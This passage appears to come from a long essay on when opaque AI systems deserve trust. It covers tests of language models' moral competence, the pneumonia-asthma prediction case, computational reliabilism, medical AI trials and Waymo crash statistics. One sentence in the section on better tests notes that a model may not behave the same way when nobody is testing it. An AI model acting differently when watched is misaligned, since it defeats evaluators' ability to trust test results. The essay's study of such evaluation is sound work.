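The experiment did not test whether GPT-4 would give the same verdict if the question were worded differently, or whether it would act on that verdict if it could. High ratings are therefore weak grounds for trusting an agent that makes decisions. They may even be cause for concern, because Aharoni and colleagues worry that people will uncritically accept harmful moral guidance when it is well written.

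### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a paper in *Nature* on how to test for moral competence as well as moral performance. They define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The triage assistant that ranks patients by the length of their notes performs well as long as length correlates with urgency, but it has no moral competence. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university's magazine, UAB Reporter (2026).

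Testing for competence is difficult because of what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. As Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) summarise it in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. When a model is trained on much of the internet, its training data includes the famous dilemmas and commentary on them, so it could give an excellent answer about a runaway trolley by reproducing what people usually write about trolleys.

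Moral competence matters even to someone with no interest in machine minds, because Haas and colleagues argue that it is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale. For example, a triage assistant that responds to urgency itself will probably cope with a new kind of patient.

Haas and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial tests, which are designed to make a facsimile fail. The cases should be new, so a model cannot have memorised the answers, and should make a wrong answer sound right. Moore and Gottlieb's Stanford lecture slides, *Moral evaluations*, include a pair of cases that would work this way. A man is infertile and doesn't know it. In one version, his father agrees to help the couple have a child, but insists on having sex with the wife and hiding it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's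 informed consent. Both versions involve a man, his son's wife and a pregnancy, so a model that mainly reacts to signs of incest may condemn them both, while one that responds to deceit and consent should treat them very differently.

Testers should also vary each case systematically. Some changes should affect the verdict. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, for example, but usually not if the lie protects a surprise party. Other changes, such as moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday, should make no difference. The format of the question shouldn't matter either, yet Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. They add that what counts as appropriate differs between cultures, and suggest that testing may eventually need a global effort to write culturally specific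 evaluations.

Two earlier experiments, reported in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), show how much the choice of cases can matter. In each, six language models and a group of lay people analysed moral scenarios, and other people (590 in the first experiment, 586 in the second) compared the analyses in pairs. The first experiment used 12 published scenarios that already left out most morally irrelevant details. The second used 12 new ones that mixed the important facts with many irrelevant ones.

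Kilov and colleagues turned the comparisons into a score β for each model, setting the lay people's score at zero. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the lay person's is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). For spotting the morally important features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 on the published scenarios, so it would win about 53% of comparisons. On the new scenarios it scored −0.35, so it would win about 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model also scored significantly below the lay people on the new scenarios, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from them.

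These models are old now, and the differences are modest. Kilov and colleagues added professional philosophers to the second experiment, and the philosophers did no better than lay people on any question. Perhaps philosophical training adds little on everyday problems, or perhaps lay judges don't recognise what it adds. If the judges are the problem, human ratings are an unreliable measure of moral competence even when the cases are good.

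### Two programs and a change of day

Suppose a care home wants a program to advise staff when a resident refuses her medicine and asks them not to tell her family. The home's policy is to respect her wish if she understands the consequences of refusing, and otherwise to tell her family. Two programs, A and B, agree on all 300 cases in a standard test. Their written justifications are also very similar and mention autonomy and the resident's capacity to decide.

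Program B has learned to treat weekend reports as a sign that a resident is confused, and it tends to do so whatever the report contains. Nobody knows about this flaw, which arose because weekend staff in the training records reported only serious incidents, most of which involved confused residents. The test does not reveal it because none of the 300 cases takes place at a weekend.

A tester writes a new case about a clear-headed woman of 82 and makes five copies that differ only in the day. The tester runs each copy 100 times, because language models often vary their answers, and counts how often each program recommends respecting the woman's wish.

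| Day in the report | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 91 | 96 |
| Tuesday | 93 | 95 |
| Thursday | 90 | 94 |
| Saturday | 92 | 10 |
| Sunday | 94 | 5 |

Someone who tested only weekdays would slightly prefer B. To measure the instability, the tester can use a method from Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. If pₖ is the rate for version k, p̄ is the average rate, K is the number of versions and n is the number of runs of each, the calculation is:

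s² = Σ(pₖ − p̄)² / (K − 1)

noise = p̄(1 − p̄) / n

instability = max(0, s² − noise)

The noise term is the variance that chance alone would produce. For program A, the average is 0.92, s² is 0.00025 and the noise is about 0.0007. The noise exceeds s², so the instability is zero. For program B, the average is 0.60, s² is about 0.230 and the noise is 0.0024. The remaining variance of 0.228 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 48 percentage points, caused entirely by a detail that has no moral importance here.

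Stability alone is not enough, because a program that always recommended silence would score perfectly. The tester also needs copies of the case in which something relevant changes and the verdict should change with it, such as one where the woman no longer knows what the medicine is for. Libert and colleagues add a condition for changes of degree, which they call monotonicity. As the danger of missing a dose rises, a program may switch from silence to telling the family, but it should not then switch back.

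### The disagreement of 2026

Studies of current models have reached very different conclusions, partly because each benchmark defines moral competence in its own way, as MINT, a research group on machine intelligence and normative theory, points out in *Language Model Moral Competence*. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) reach a pessimistic conclusion. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who could save his dying wife by stealing a drug he cannot afford. Each model answered each dilemma under three kinds of instruction. A language model graded over 600 answers on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from fear of punishment at stage 1, through respect for rules at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6.

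| Stage | Model answers | Typical human figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Even the smallest model mostly produced answers at the top two stages. Most models chose actions that broadly matched the stage of their reasoning. But some, above all GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, argued from high principles and then chose actions that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch moral decoupling. They think training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

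The finding about language is convincing. These models produce mature vocabulary easily, so its use proves little. The decoupling of reasons from choices is harder to interpret. Kohlberg graded people's reasons, not their choices, and someone at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug. A model that appeals to universal principles and then tells Heinz to obey the law may just be interpreting those principles as favouring the law. Kasat and colleagues also treat the models' similar grades on all six dilemmas as a sign of rigidity, but two answers can both earn a stage 5 while drawing on quite different facts.

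*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that pessimists about LLMs' moral reasoning have overstated their case. It re-examines *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral cases with marking schemes by professional philosophers. Each scheme lists 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover, and a language model checks which of them an answer covers. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75%.

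Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written marking schemes while the models had written free analyses, so they asked the models to write marking schemes too. On a sample of 100 cases, the schemes by three leading models captured 84 to 89% of the philosophers' content, compared with 68 to 72% for the same models' free analyses. Across 11 models, on 100 cases chosen to favour the humans, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points made only by models and 2,542 made only by philosophers. Many of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers might not count these as moral considerations.

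They also found problems with the philosophers' criteria. MoReBench's instructions require each criterion to be general enough that most good answers would meet it, but 44% failed this requirement, often because they combined several demands. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is good evidence that the original scores underestimated what models know about moral problems, but weaker evidence about their reasoning. The small model Gemma 3 4B rose from 69.7 to 89.0 and finished above the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4, at 84.2. It seems more likely that the revised test mostly rewards mentioning the right topics than that a very small model reasons about morality almost as well as the best ones. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that marking schemes cannot be used to check whether a recommendation follows logically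 from the analysis, and that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. Nobody has given human philosophers the models' original task, so it is also unclear what score a competent person would get.

Henselmans and colleagues tried to test the reasoning more directly by checking whether a model could defend it. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. For each response, a judge model identified the type of argument and asked the critical questions that go with it. For an argument from consequences, for example, one such question is how likely those consequences are. Two judge models then graded the defence on whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. The two judges agreed on whether a defence failed in 89.6% of cases, and humans settled the rest.

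Most models did well. Of the graded defences, 18.2% failed on at least one criterion, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. These two failed about half the time, while GPT-5.4 failed 1% of the time. Models usually failed by qualifying their claims so much under questioning that the argument no longer supported the verdict. Only 2.1% of defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Henselmans and colleagues point out that conceding to a good objection can be right in a real conversation, and their grading doesn't separate justified concessions from evasions.

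They conclude that their results disconfirm the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis for this set of dilemmas. This depends on their assumption that a facsimile would collapse when someone challenges the steps of its argument. But the books and forums that teach a model how people argue also teach it how they answer objections, so a good enough facsimile could survive the questions. The experiment does rule out a crude one that can only recite an opening statement. It also gives a reason for caution about justifications. Every model whose reasoning they could read used a different type of argument in its justification from the one in its earlier written reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. (Whether written reasoning reveals the real cause of a decision is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

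The same team got much worse results when they tested the models' choices. Libert and colleagues put nine models in charge of three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The team wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five severity levels and ran every combination 100 times. They also ran trials in which everyone involved agreed on the right action.

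They judged the ambiguous trials only on consistency and counted neither choice as wrong. Even so, no model behaved coherently across all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording a scenario without changing its severity shifted the rate of a choice by 99 percentage points. Together with the results of Henselmans and colleagues, this suggests that a model can defend a verdict skilfully and still reach the opposite one when somebody rephrases the problem.

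Libert and colleagues infer that agents based on language models may not yet be something anyone can meaningfully align with human values, but three scenarios are a narrow basis for such a general claim. Their finding that success in one job did not predict success in another may be more useful. It counts against certifying an agent as morally competent in general, and it supports Vijayaraghavan and Badea's advice to trust an opaque agent only for a specific task.

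### How far better tests can go

Behavioural tests can expose a facsimile if someone tests a case where its answers differ from those of a competent agent. The tester at the care home caught program B because she thought of changing the day. But if the reports contain 20 details that should not matter, each with two possible values, a single case has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions, and testing each version 100 times takes more than 100 million runs. Random sampling would probably find a flaw that affects every weekend report, but it could easily miss one that appears only when a temporary nurse reports on a resident over 90 on a Sunday. Behavioural tests are also reliable only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which is not always true.

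The problem becomes much smaller if the home restricts what the program receives. Suppose the program receives only a form that staff fill in, with six questions and four possible answers to each. The home could then check all 4⁶ = 4,096 possible cases, and the day could not affect the advice because the form leaves it out. The home would not need to know how the network works, but it would have to trust staff to fill in the form correctly, and six questions might leave out something important about a resident. This kind of check is not possible for a program that accepts free text or holds conversations.

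If two programs gave the same answers in every possible case, it would not matter to the residents that one was a facsimile, though it would matter to a philosopher asking whether the program understood anything or deserved credit. For someone deciding whether to rely on the program, the facsimile problem mostly concerns cases that nobody has tested. Better tests reduce the problem and can almost remove it if the task is narrow enough.

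Tests are less helpful for repairs, because the tester cannot tell from the results that program B's fault comes from how weekend staff wrote their reports. The developers could retrain B until the Saturday and Sunday figures rose to 95, but B might still give the wrong advice on Christmas Day if the same staff also wrote the reports on public holidays.

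## Medical prediction: trusting an algorithm for its reliability

Medical forecasts are easier to check than moral advice because people eventually find out whether the patient lived. If good results alone can justify trust in an opaque program, they should do so in medicine. Yet the developers of the field's best-known example, a 1990s neural network, refused to use it on patients, even though it predicted deaths more accurately than their other models.

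### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) looks back at the project that produced this network. The project aimed to estimate each pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

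The team compared its models by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, scored 0.77. On a second dataset the neural network's lead was only about 0.02.

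The team also trained a less accurate model that produced if-then rules anyone could read. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalled that one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, so the team asked them about the rule. The doctors decided that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

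Invented figures show how this true pattern could lead to a dangerous recommendation. Suppose that under ordinary care 11% of patients without asthma die and 20% of patients with asthma would die, but that asthma patients receive intensive care, which reduces their death rate to 5%. The records contain only the 5%, so a model trained on them correctly predicts that asthma patients die less often and classes them as low risk. If the hospital then sends them home, they lose the intensive care that made their risk low, and at least 20% of them die.

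Without looking inside the network, Caruana and colleagues inferred that it had learned this pattern. That is plausible, since the logistic regression model had learned it too. They could have tried to repair the network, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home as well. The team used logistic regression instead, because they could correct it just by changing asthma's weight from negative to positive or zero.

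### Why the test data could not reveal the error

Developers normally keep some records out of training and test the model on them afterwards. The second pneumonia dataset had 14,199 patients, with 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. This kind of test can expose a network that has memorised its training patients or learned chance patterns in the sample. But the asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care, so with the invented figures, the model correctly forecasts that 5% of them will die.

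Checking each subgroup separately, as Vijayaraghavan and Badea recommend, would not help either, because the forecasts for asthma patients are accurate. If the developers corrected the model to rate asthma patients as high risk, its score on the test records would probably fall, because most of those patients survived.

A silent trial has the same weakness. If a hospital ran the pneumonia model for a year without acting on its output, doctors would keep sending asthma patients to intensive care and the forecasts would look excellent. The fault appears only when the forecasts change patients' care. A randomised trial in which the model influenced admissions could reveal it, but some asthma patients might die as a result. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise care to get cleaner data.

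In one sense, what the network had learned was true. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to know how many of its customers will die under present care. A model that treats asthma as lowering the risk of death would make the company's financial forecasts more accurate. The same model is not reliable for a doctor deciding whom to admit, so an AUC of 0.86 means little unless we know what the model will be used for.

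### Computational reliabilism

Many philosophers have defended trust in programs that nobody can follow by appealing to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, someone who sees a bus in good light is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about optics. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations, which perform too many steps for anyone to check. They named four sources of reliability: verification and validation, which test the program and compare its results with the world; robustness analysis; a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations; and expert knowledge.

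*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends this "computational reliabilism" to machine learning. Durán says a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. A good record is not enough, because he thinks of reliability as a disposition. A reliable algorithm would usually give correct results across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet. He groups the signs of reliability into three types, which the right-hand column applies to a hospital.

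| Type of indicator | What it covers | A hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, handling of data, validation, past successes and failures of the methods | Engineers test the model on held-out records |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge, and the theories and concepts that developers build into the algorithm | Doctors check that the model's categories make medical sense |
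| Social construction of reliability | Debate, experiments, replication, acceptance or rejection by a community | Other hospitals repeat the evaluation and dispute its results |

None of these requires anyone to trace how the algorithm reached an output. Durán's favourite example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches scientific papers and other biomedical data for new uses of existing drugs. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug might expose some patients to herpes infections. The researchers largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported their original proposal. This case favours reliabilism because scientists could test the drug before doctors relied on the suggestion. The pneumonia model would have made a new recommendation for each patient, and there would have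 been no time to test it.

Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM sold Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the local doctors' choices. (Disagreement with local doctors does not prove that Watson was wrong, though it does mean that the American results were not enough to rely on.)

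Under his definition, whether a user is justified in believing an algorithm's output depends on whether the algorithm is reliable, and she need not know that it is. The hospital that bought its surgical program because of a brochure would be just as justified in believing the outputs as the hospital that tested its copy for a year. But an assessor has to find out which programs are reliable, so the indicators are the useful part of the theory for her.

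### A suspect's face

Durán tests his theory on a program for identifying criminals. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 were of people without convictions, and the rest were of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs the first time.

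Suppose a detective gives the network a suspect's photograph and it outputs "criminal". Durán thinks she has no good reason to believe this. The technical indicators seem to give her one, but the network fails the other two types. What counts as a crime depends on law and society, and the network has no connection with research on the causes or psychology of crime. Its outputs also have no support from the wider scientific debate. He thinks looking inside the network would not help her much. It might show that the curve of the suspect's mouth determined the output, but the curve still would not be evidence of a crime.

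The accuracy figure is also less impressive than it looks. Durán takes it to mean that about 95% of the network's answers are correct, but the figure is an AUC, which measures ranking, and the share of correct answers depends on the threshold the user sets. Even on his reading, if the police scanned 10,000 people, of whom 100 were criminals, the network would flag 95 of the criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so about 84% of the people it flagged would be innocent. Wu and Zhang's photographs hide this problem because roughly two in five of the people in them were criminals.

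Durán's verdict on the network is sensible, but it doesn't fit well with his definition of reliability. Under that definition, a network that gives true answers most of the time in the conditions of its use is reliable, however poor the science behind it. He could reply that poor science makes the accuracy unlikely to last, and he does doubt that the network would stay accurate on a larger and more diverse set of photographs. But Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, accept that people can call this same network reliable because it is accurate, and say instead that nobody can trust its outputs. If the theory's main defender can classify the same program in both ways, two hospital committees could easily disagree about it. Durán admits that the theory has no weights for combining the indicators.

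### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that people who demand explanations from medical AI misunderstand medicine. London opposes the old requirement that an expert system should justify its advice by the principles of its field. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it works. They rely on evidence that patients who take these drugs do better. Theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors, so London prefers careful measurements of a program's accuracy to a plausible story about its reasoning.

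London's comparison with drugs is strong, but it supports only opaque programs that have gone through a trial of their actual use. In a modern drug trial, some patients get the drug and others don't, and researchers compare the results. This tests the intervention that doctors will later use. The pneumonia network had only been shown to forecast outcomes under existing care, which is like noticing in old records that people who took a drug lived longer.

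In one such trial, Sweden's MASAI, more than 100,000 women had breast screening either with or without a deep-learning program. Without it, two radiologists read every scan. With it, the program scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only one radiologist read each low-scoring scan. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists found 338 cancers with the program and 262 without it, in groups of nearly equal size. Those using the program also did 44% fewer readings. In 2026 the trial team reported in *The Lancet* that cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. Such cancers are often ones that radiologists missed. The difference is small, but it is good evidence that doing fewer readings did not lead radiologists to overlook more dangerous tumours.

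Nobody had to understand the network to obtain these results. They are much better grounds for trust than a high AUC, because the trial measured what happened when the program changed how radiologists worked. But the trial tested the program together with radiologists, so it provides little evidence about what would happen without them. Blackman makes a similar distinction in a 2025 review of the arguments about explainability in medicine, finding a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

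Keeping a doctor involved helps only if she can still do the work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. If the doctors did lose skill from using AI, a program with an excellent record can make doctors less able to catch its mistakes.

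### Models that people can read from the start

Warren von Eschenbach argues in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021) that transparency is necessary for trust, because people who don't understand how a system reaches its conclusions cannot judge whether it deserves their confidence. He admits that methods for explaining neural networks leave them opaque to most people, and therefore advises making the wider system of developers, institutions and users more trustworthy. This is close to Durán's social indicators, although Durán doesn't regard transparency as essential. The MASAI results count against the strong version of von Eschenbach's claim, at least if trust means justified reliance, because they give radiologists good grounds to rely on a program they cannot follow.

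In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin asks why anyone should accept an opaque model when a readable one would do as well. She finds post-hoc explanations inadequate. An explanation that always matched the model would be a readable copy of it, so nobody would need the original, and one that sometimes fails to match will mislead people in those cases. Durán and Pozzi argue that if a second program explains the first, someone has to justify trust in the second, perhaps with a third. A model that people can read directly avoids this regress.

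*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions and can make clinicians and AI more accurate when they work together. That may well be true in daily use, but it is a weak response to the problem the pneumonia team faced, because they needed to know what the model had learned about patient groups they had not thought of.

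Caruana and colleagues built a readable model for the old pneumonia data. Its formula is:

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The model adds up the contributions and converts the total s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to 13.6%. If asthma subtracts 0.30 (an invented figure), the risk falls to 10.4%. A doctor who sees the −0.30 can change it to +0.30, and the risk becomes 17.5%. The model has 56 curves and heat maps, so she can look at all of them.

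The accuracy figures support Rudin. The readmission column concerns another task, forecasting which of about 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Curves with pairs of features | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

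On these tasks, making the models readable barely reduced their accuracy. But Caruana and colleagues used the pneumonia dataset on which the neural network's original lead had been small, and gave no result for the one on which it had led by 0.09. The readmission model also has more than 4,000 terms, and nobody will read them all. Caruana and colleagues showed the six most important terms for each of three patients, which helps those patients' doctors but is far from an audit of the model. Their method also needs inputs that mean something individually, such as age or blood pressure. A single pixel in a breast scan means very little, so Rudin's case is weaker there.

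The readable model again showed asthma as lowering the risk of death. It also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. The model's curves showed the patterns, but the researchers would have to investigate how the patients were treated to learn the cause.

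### Doctors and judges are opaque too

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues object that critics hold machines to a double standard. A judge who gives reasons for a sentence may be wrong about why they chose it, since psychologists have found that people often misreport why they acted. Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms should offer the reason-based explanations people expect from each other, and that asking for more is unfair. The human standard isn't especially high in medicine either. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that clinicians routinely overestimate their ability to make predictions and undervalue statistical methods, which often outperform them.

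The best reply comes from Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), who argue in *Learning to Live with Strange Error* that it matters what errors are like as well as how many there are. They imagine an oncologist who is right about 950 patients in 1,000 and a program that is right about 990. The two disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. A simple reliabilist would side with the program. But suppose the oncologist's mistakes each shorten a patient's life by one month on average, and the program's by a year. Per 1,000 patients, the oncologist's 50 mistakes would take away 50 months of life in total, and the program's 10 mistakes would take away 120.

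People can often ignore what kinds of mistakes a human expert makes, because they roughly know them already, but they can't do this with a neural network. Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow an example from Humphreys, in which a man called Roger is nearly always right about whether a photograph shows a cube, but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. After one such answer, most people would doubt that Roger had ever known what he was looking at.

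Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people cannot notice or would consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the truth would find the answer radically wrong. In a famous case, researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Some unaltered photographs cause similar mistakes.

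It is less clear how often this happens in medicine. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a program can make a radical mistake if it only decides whether a disease is present, and they expect more of these mistakes from programs that choose among hundreds of diagnoses. Their medical example is a program that diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis, which isn't very strange, since both can cause headaches, vomiting and confusion. The asthma error does not meet their definition, because asthma is plainly relevant to pneumonia and underestimating risk is an ordinary kind of mistake. It could still have killed people, so a program can be unsafe even if it makes no strange errors.

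To limit strange errors, Humphreys suggests counting a model as reliable only if no input can push its answer further than some distance δ from the truth, where experts choose δ by judging how similar the possible answers are. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that nobody can test every input, so nobody can be sure that a model meets the limit. A hospital that enforced it might also have to replace an accurate model that is occasionally bizarre with one that makes more mistakes, but of a familiar kind. They also argue that developers cannot be blamed for failing to foresee a particular strange error, and want schemes that compensate patients even when nobody is at fault.

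Durán and Pozzi accept that rare but grave failures are a problem for computational reliabilism. If a cancer program with an excellent record misclassifies one sick patient as healthy, it is still reliable according to the theory, and they leave open whether doctors may go on relying on it. A reliabilist can partly meet this objection by weighing errors by the harm they do. But she can only weigh errors that have been observed, which is a serious restriction when the worst errors are rare, because a limited track record may contain few or none of them.

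### Whether the indicators catch the asthma error

Durán discusses the asthma case, though he describes the model as a neural network when the rule-based model exposed the pattern. He thinks the technical and scientific indicators were present but the system failed the social one. Physicians expected the forecasts to be based on the same standard of care for everyone, but the data came from patients who had received different standards of care.

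Because he views reliability as a disposition, computational reliabilism also does not force anyone to call the network reliable for this use, which is the right result. An appropriate range of cases for an admissions program has to include asthma patients whom the hospital sends home, and the network would usually have been wrong about them. It is harder to explain how anyone could have known this.

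The physicians could object only because they had seen the rule. If the team had trained only the network, it would have presented a good AUC, and the physicians would have had nothing to dispute. The social indicator worked because two things outside the network were transparent, namely a readable model trained on the same data and the way hospitals had treated the patients in the records. A reliabilist can accept both as evidence because they are outside the network, but without that transparency the indicators would probably have favoured a dangerous program.

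The team could perhaps have found the fault without the readable model. With black-box access, an engineer can take a patient's record, change "asthma" from no to yes, and see whether the forecast falls. The records had only 46 features, so she could test each one in an afternoon. Durán and Pozzi describe a more elaborate version, Quantitative Input Influence, which measures how much groups of inputs affect an output. If the fault depends on a combination of features, the work grows quickly, because there are 1,035 pairs and 15,180 sets of three. Some changes would also produce records that no real patient could have.

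Once the engineer has found the effect of asthma, she still needs a doctor to tell her that its direction is suspicious. The doctor needs to know what care the patients received before she can say whether the forecast would hold for someone at home. The right repair also depends on the cause. Caruana warns that deleting the asthma field does not solve the problem. The pneumonia records also included wheezing, for example, which a retrained network could use to identify many of the same patients.

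Durán and Pozzi worry about "the tyranny of the few", in which assessors give too much weight to the few indicators they have. A hospital is in this position when it buys a model from a company that keeps its training records secret. The hospital could still discover that the predicted risk of death falls when a patient is recorded as having asthma. But it could not tell whether asthma patients had been at lower risk all along or had survived because of intensive care, and it would still have to decide whether to send the next one home.

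## Driverless cars: what a safety record can prove

A driverless car can build up better evidence than the pneumonia network had, because the car's record comes from making its own decisions on real streets. When one of those decisions injures somebody, people usually find out. The network's good scores, by contrast, came from patients whom doctors were treating in the usual way.

Trained networks in driverless cars pick out pedestrians and vehicles in the sensor data and predict where each will go. The software then chooses a path and a speed. Most of its moral decisions are routine. Every time the car overtakes a cyclist, it exposes her to a small risk of death so that its passenger arrives a little sooner. Nobody can tell from the networks' weights why the car left her one metre of room instead of two, so outsiders mostly judge the car by how often it hurts people.

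### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers on city streets, excluding freeways. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
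|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals in the last column were calculated from Waymo's published figures, treating the human rates as exact. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The last is based on about 183 Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 1,024.

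The size of the reduction varies a lot by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so some involve human drivers who ran into a Waymo. The totals don't show whether those drivers were careless or the cars brake in ways that people don't expect, which an engineer would need to know before changing anything.

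The comparison is Waymo's own, but outsiders can check much of it because operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and Waymo publishes its mileage and the list of crashes it used. Its researchers had earlier published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars from all companies with the mix for human drivers, which doesn't require mileage. It cannot show how often the cars crash, but its results agree with the especially large reductions that Kusano and colleagues found in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

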